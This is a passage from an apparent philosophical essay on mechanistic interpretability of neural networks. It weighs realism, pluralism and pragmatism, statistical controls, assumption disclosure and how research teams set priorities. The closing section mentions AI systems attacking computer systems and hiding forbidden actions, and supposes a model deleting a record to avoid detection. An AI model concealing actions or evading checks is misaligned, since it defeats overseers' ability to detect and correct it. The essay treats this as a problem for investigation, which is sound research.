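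It is harder to decide whether two accounts conflict when no experiment could favour either. Méloux and colleagues compare this situation to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian version. Take a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with position *x*, velocity *v* and momentum *p*. The Lagrangian version uses the quantity

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

and selects the path for which the total of L over time stays the same, to a first approximation, when we alter the path very slightly. The Hamiltonian version uses the energy

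H = p²/2m + ½kx²

and has rules for how position and momentum change from one moment to the next. Both imply that the weight's acceleration is −kx/m. Méloux and colleagues regard the two versions as incompatible because they posit different underlying entities. But a standard procedure turns either version into the other, so we could also call them one theory in two forms, and then there is no conflict to resolve. The comparing and copying explanations raise the same question. They conflict only if the claim that B1 is a variable in the device means more than that we can divide the device's states in that way.

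The analogy with biology has limits. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and a biologist can show how their opening makes a neuron fire. But some entries in a large dictionary combine several entries from a small one, as "red square" combines "red" and "square", so dictionaries of different sizes may not be levels of a single mechanism. Pluralists can answer that scientists also use models that divide the same system in different, non-nested ways. They then have to explain how the models fit together. Until they do, we can't tell whether two dictionaries complement each other or one is simply worse.

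On a pluralist view, many choices about how to divide up a network are conceptually indeterminate until researchers specify a purpose, after which experiments can show which division serves it best. Williams and colleagues think that making this explicit would help distinguish "real empirical roadblocks from mere artifacts of explanatory schemes". Whether pluralism is right about networks is partly an empirical question. If one decomposition proved best for controlling outputs, understanding generalisation and detecting deception, it would be reasonable to call it privileged, whether or not biological systems have a privileged decomposition.

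### Pragmatism

Pragmatists ask only that an explanation be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view as a response to the thousands of rival explanations they counted in small networks. If all the rivals let people predict and control a network, having several may do no harm. Joshi and colleagues describe a related view, constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed around 1980. On this view, science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, and a scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about what nobody can observe.

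Constructive empiricism applies to networks in an unusual way, because researchers can observe every activation. They can't directly observe the variables of a candidate algorithm, which are summaries of activations rather than hidden objects like electrons. A constructive empiricist can use a dictionary entry to predict and steer a language model without deciding whether the entry is a real part of the model.

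Some large research groups have moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. A talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for problems in AI safety. As Joshi and colleagues note, this approach avoids a known mistake. A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately and still reveal little about what the model has learned, and a practical task is more likely to expose this shortcoming.

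An explanation can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. A probe can predict each word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, with more than 97% accuracy. But similar probes can learn labels assigned at random. And when researchers removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT remained almost as good at its main task of predicting words. The claim that BERT represents parts of speech is therefore adequate for labeling words but a poor guide to the effects of editing the activations. Pragmatists can accept this example, because an explanation that wrongly predicts the effects of an edit is not useful to someone making that edit.

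Inputs that nobody has tried pose a harder problem. Joshi and colleagues list edits to models that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes and steering directions that become unreliable on unfamiliar text. Past success offers only limited protection. Suppose an explanation has made correct predictions for 3,000 randomly chosen inputs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. We can therefore be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of the same kind, but the calculation doesn't apply to inputs of a different kind.

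Suppose a direction detects favourable restaurant reviews perfectly in every test, but all the favourable reviews in the test data praise the food and all the unfavourable ones complain about the service. The direction may track the writer's opinion or whether the review is about food. A review that praises the service would distinguish these explanations. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. A researcher who notices that opinion and topic never varied separately knows to look for this failure before it happens.

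Pragmatists can count predictions about new inputs among the uses of an explanation, which makes their standard almost as demanding as the realist's. These predictions come from the details of the explanation and don't depend on believing that it is true. For example, the Pizza algorithm implies that a network with only one circle will fail on pairs of numbers at opposite sides of it, and someone who regards the algorithm as a convenient fiction can make the same prediction. But a pragmatist who is satisfied with good results on today's tests has less reason to look for those details, and so may not foresee such a failure.

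For a pragmatist, empirical indeterminacy matters when the rival explanations lead to different predictions that someone cares about. Conceptual indeterminacy is mostly harmless on this view, because two explanations that agree on every prediction and intervention are equally good. It causes practical problems only when one description is much easier to work with than the other.

### Ordinary confirmation

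Scientists also choose between theories by how simple they are and how well they fit what is known in related fields. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to choose between underdetermined physical theories can also single out the computation a device performs. If they are right, the claim "this device computes AND" is no harder to justify than many hypotheses in physics.

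The locust neuron that seems either to add or to multiply supports their view. The two descriptions have different implications for the neuron's surroundings, so a biologist who examines those surroundings is gathering ordinary evidence about which description is correct.

Cases in which the rivals share every physical fact are different. Bayes' rule shows how a body of evidence T should change the odds between two explanations, A and B:

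P(A given T) / P(B given T) = [P(T given A) / P(T given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict every possible result equally well, the ratio in the first bracket is always 1, so no number of experiments changes the odds. Any preference has to come from the second bracket, which represents how plausible the explanations were to begin with. Simplicity can affect that plausibility. For example, a labelling of an electronic gate that treats high voltage as 1 on weekdays and 0 at weekends fits every measurement, but its needless complexity makes it implausible. However, the labelling that makes the gate an AND gate is as simple as the one that makes it an OR gate, and each fits the rest of the system equally well if we relabel the rest to match.

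In physics, a scientist can treat simplicity as a sign of which hidden process is real. By Quine's criterion, two descriptions of a network that agree on every weight, activation and effect of intervention leave no such difference to discover. If one is simpler, that is a reason to adopt it but not to think the other false. This may be all Papayannopoulos and colleagues need, since choosing the simpler description can be rational even if it reveals no further fact about the network.

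Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which might make simplicity less a matter of taste. We could compare explanations by the length of the shortest program that expresses each. The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a translator between them. If one explanation is a million symbols shorter than its rival and the translators take a thousand symbols, it will be shorter in both languages. Switching languages could easily reverse a difference of three symbols between two descriptions of a small circuit. Compression can therefore rule out very complicated alignment maps, such as a lookup table for millions of inputs, but it rarely gives a reason to choose between two short descriptions.

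### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task. The researchers wanted to show what happens when scientists run thousands of tests without allowing for chance. If each of 10,000 points in a scan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, we should expect about ten.

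Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a version of BERT that had random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. The obvious remedy is to run the same method on randomised networks and accept a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. When Méloux and colleagues did this with probes, some findings disappeared and the rest became much weaker.

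They consider this control a very weak test, because a method can pass it and still leave many explanations possible. More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Before looking for one, a researcher has to specify the questions it should answer, how much each question matters, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The best explanation has the lowest average error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

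One example is the network that computes XOR separately in two groups of neurons and outputs 1 if either group outputs 1. In this example, the input is one for which the correct output is 1, and removing a group sets its contribution to 0.

| Removed | Network's output | "Only group 1 matters" | "Only group 2 matters" | "Either group is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
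| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wrong predictions | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the researcher asks only about the undisturbed network, all three explanations are perfect and the task is not identifiable. If all four questions count equally, "either group is enough" is the unique best explanation. But if the researcher allows only explanations that name a single group, as someone looking for "the" circuit might, the first two tie at 1/4, and repeating the experiments will not separate them.

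We therefore cannot tell from a tie alone which kind of indeterminacy is present. Asking more questions breaks the tie in the undisturbed network, so that choice was empirically indeterminate. For the tie between the single groups, we need a better list of candidates. A tie is conceptual only if no possible question would break it, as with the tie between AND and OR.

Méloux and colleagues write that "there is no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network", but that once a researcher has fixed the task, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. This combines the pluralist's freedom to choose a goal with the realist's demand for a right answer. One objection is that it moves the disagreement to how the task is fixed. Two researchers who allow different alignment maps can get different results for the same network without either making a statistical mistake. If they state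 their assumptions, they can at least see where they disagree.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to follow economists, who usually state the conditions under which their data would reveal a cause. Researchers who make a causal claim about a network would have to name their method of establishing causes, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what follows if they fail. One assumption behind activation patching is that the patch does not work through a normally dormant pathway. A large effect on the output cannot confirm this, because a patch that worked through a dormant pathway in the three-neuron network still got a perfect score.

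They checked current practice in two audits. In the first, one person searched the main text of ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them partially and four did not state them at all. In the second, two coders examined 30 papers, and neither found a dedicated section in any of them. Under a strict rule for resolving the coders' disagreements, 19 of the 30 papers offered a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions. Under a looser rule, 26 did.

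The second audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions. Their ratings of how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions matched for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and do not claim that the counts represent the whole field. The ten-paper audit is more informative, but one coder's judgement of ten papers cannot establish how common the problem is.

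Joshi and colleagues found a related pattern in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They distinguished three levels of causal claim, using a model's refusals as an example. The weakest is that activations predict whether the model refuses, the next is that changing them makes it refuse more often, and the strongest is that a particular change would have stopped it from answering a particular harmful request. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who used these words may have meant something weaker.

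Disclosing an assumption cannot remove conceptual indeterminacy when the assumption itself is unclear. Whether a pathway in the three-neuron network counts as dormant depends on the variables we use to describe the network, so two researchers could both state that their patches avoid dormant pathways and mean different things, unless they also state their variables. Lin and Liu recognise that a required section could turn into standard phrases that nobody reads critically, and they want reviewers to look for assumptions that some result could refute.

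### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Researchers can't tell from a list of assumptions which experiment to run next, so Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions based on the history of neuroscience. In this sequence, researchers first ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, and whether neurons, features, circuits or something else are the right units for the behaviour. They then find out whether the network uses the information they have found, what each part does with it and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they check what stays the same under other conditions and use the answer to reconsider their choice of units.

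In one of their examples, mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the wait neurons in both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained the activity by itself, the two might have held redundant copies, or each might have needed the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. These results support the view that the halves are partly redundant, and that each can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. Researchers could not have learned this by silencing only one half, just as they would have missed the three important connections in GPT-2 small by removing one connection at a time.

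Pluralists treat the choice of unit mainly as a matter of purpose, whereas Hu and colleagues treat it as an empirical hypothesis. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although the components implementing it changed. This favours describing such circuits by their algorithm if we want to know what the models have in common. But an engineer repairing one model needs to know which components it uses, even if no other model uses the same ones. Experiments can establish which descriptions remain stable under a given change, but they can't establish which changes a researcher should care about.

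### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking the network down into interpretable components and describing how they interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction.

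The announcement is evidence that complete explanation is difficult, since a well-funded team pursued it for years and found other methods more productive, but it is weak evidence about whether a complete explanation would be unique. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take, and the company needs to know why. A realist can accept all this and conclude that the true explanation exists but would take too long to find. A pluralist will welcome the several levels of abstraction, and a pragmatist will welcome the emphasis on present needs. The announcement would count against realism only if the team had found that careful researchers with the same aims and all the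 relevant measurements still arrived at conflicting explanations.

The new priorities do not remove questions of truth either. Lindsey observes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose a model deletes a record of something it was not allowed to do. It may have done so to avoid detection or as routine tidying. An investigator needs to know which happened in that case, and an explanation that only helps to prevent future deletions does not answer the question. Interventions might show, for example, that the model keeps the record when researchers suppress its internal signal that someone is checking. Some of the dispute could remain after every such experiment if people disagree about what an internal state must do to count as an intention to hide something.
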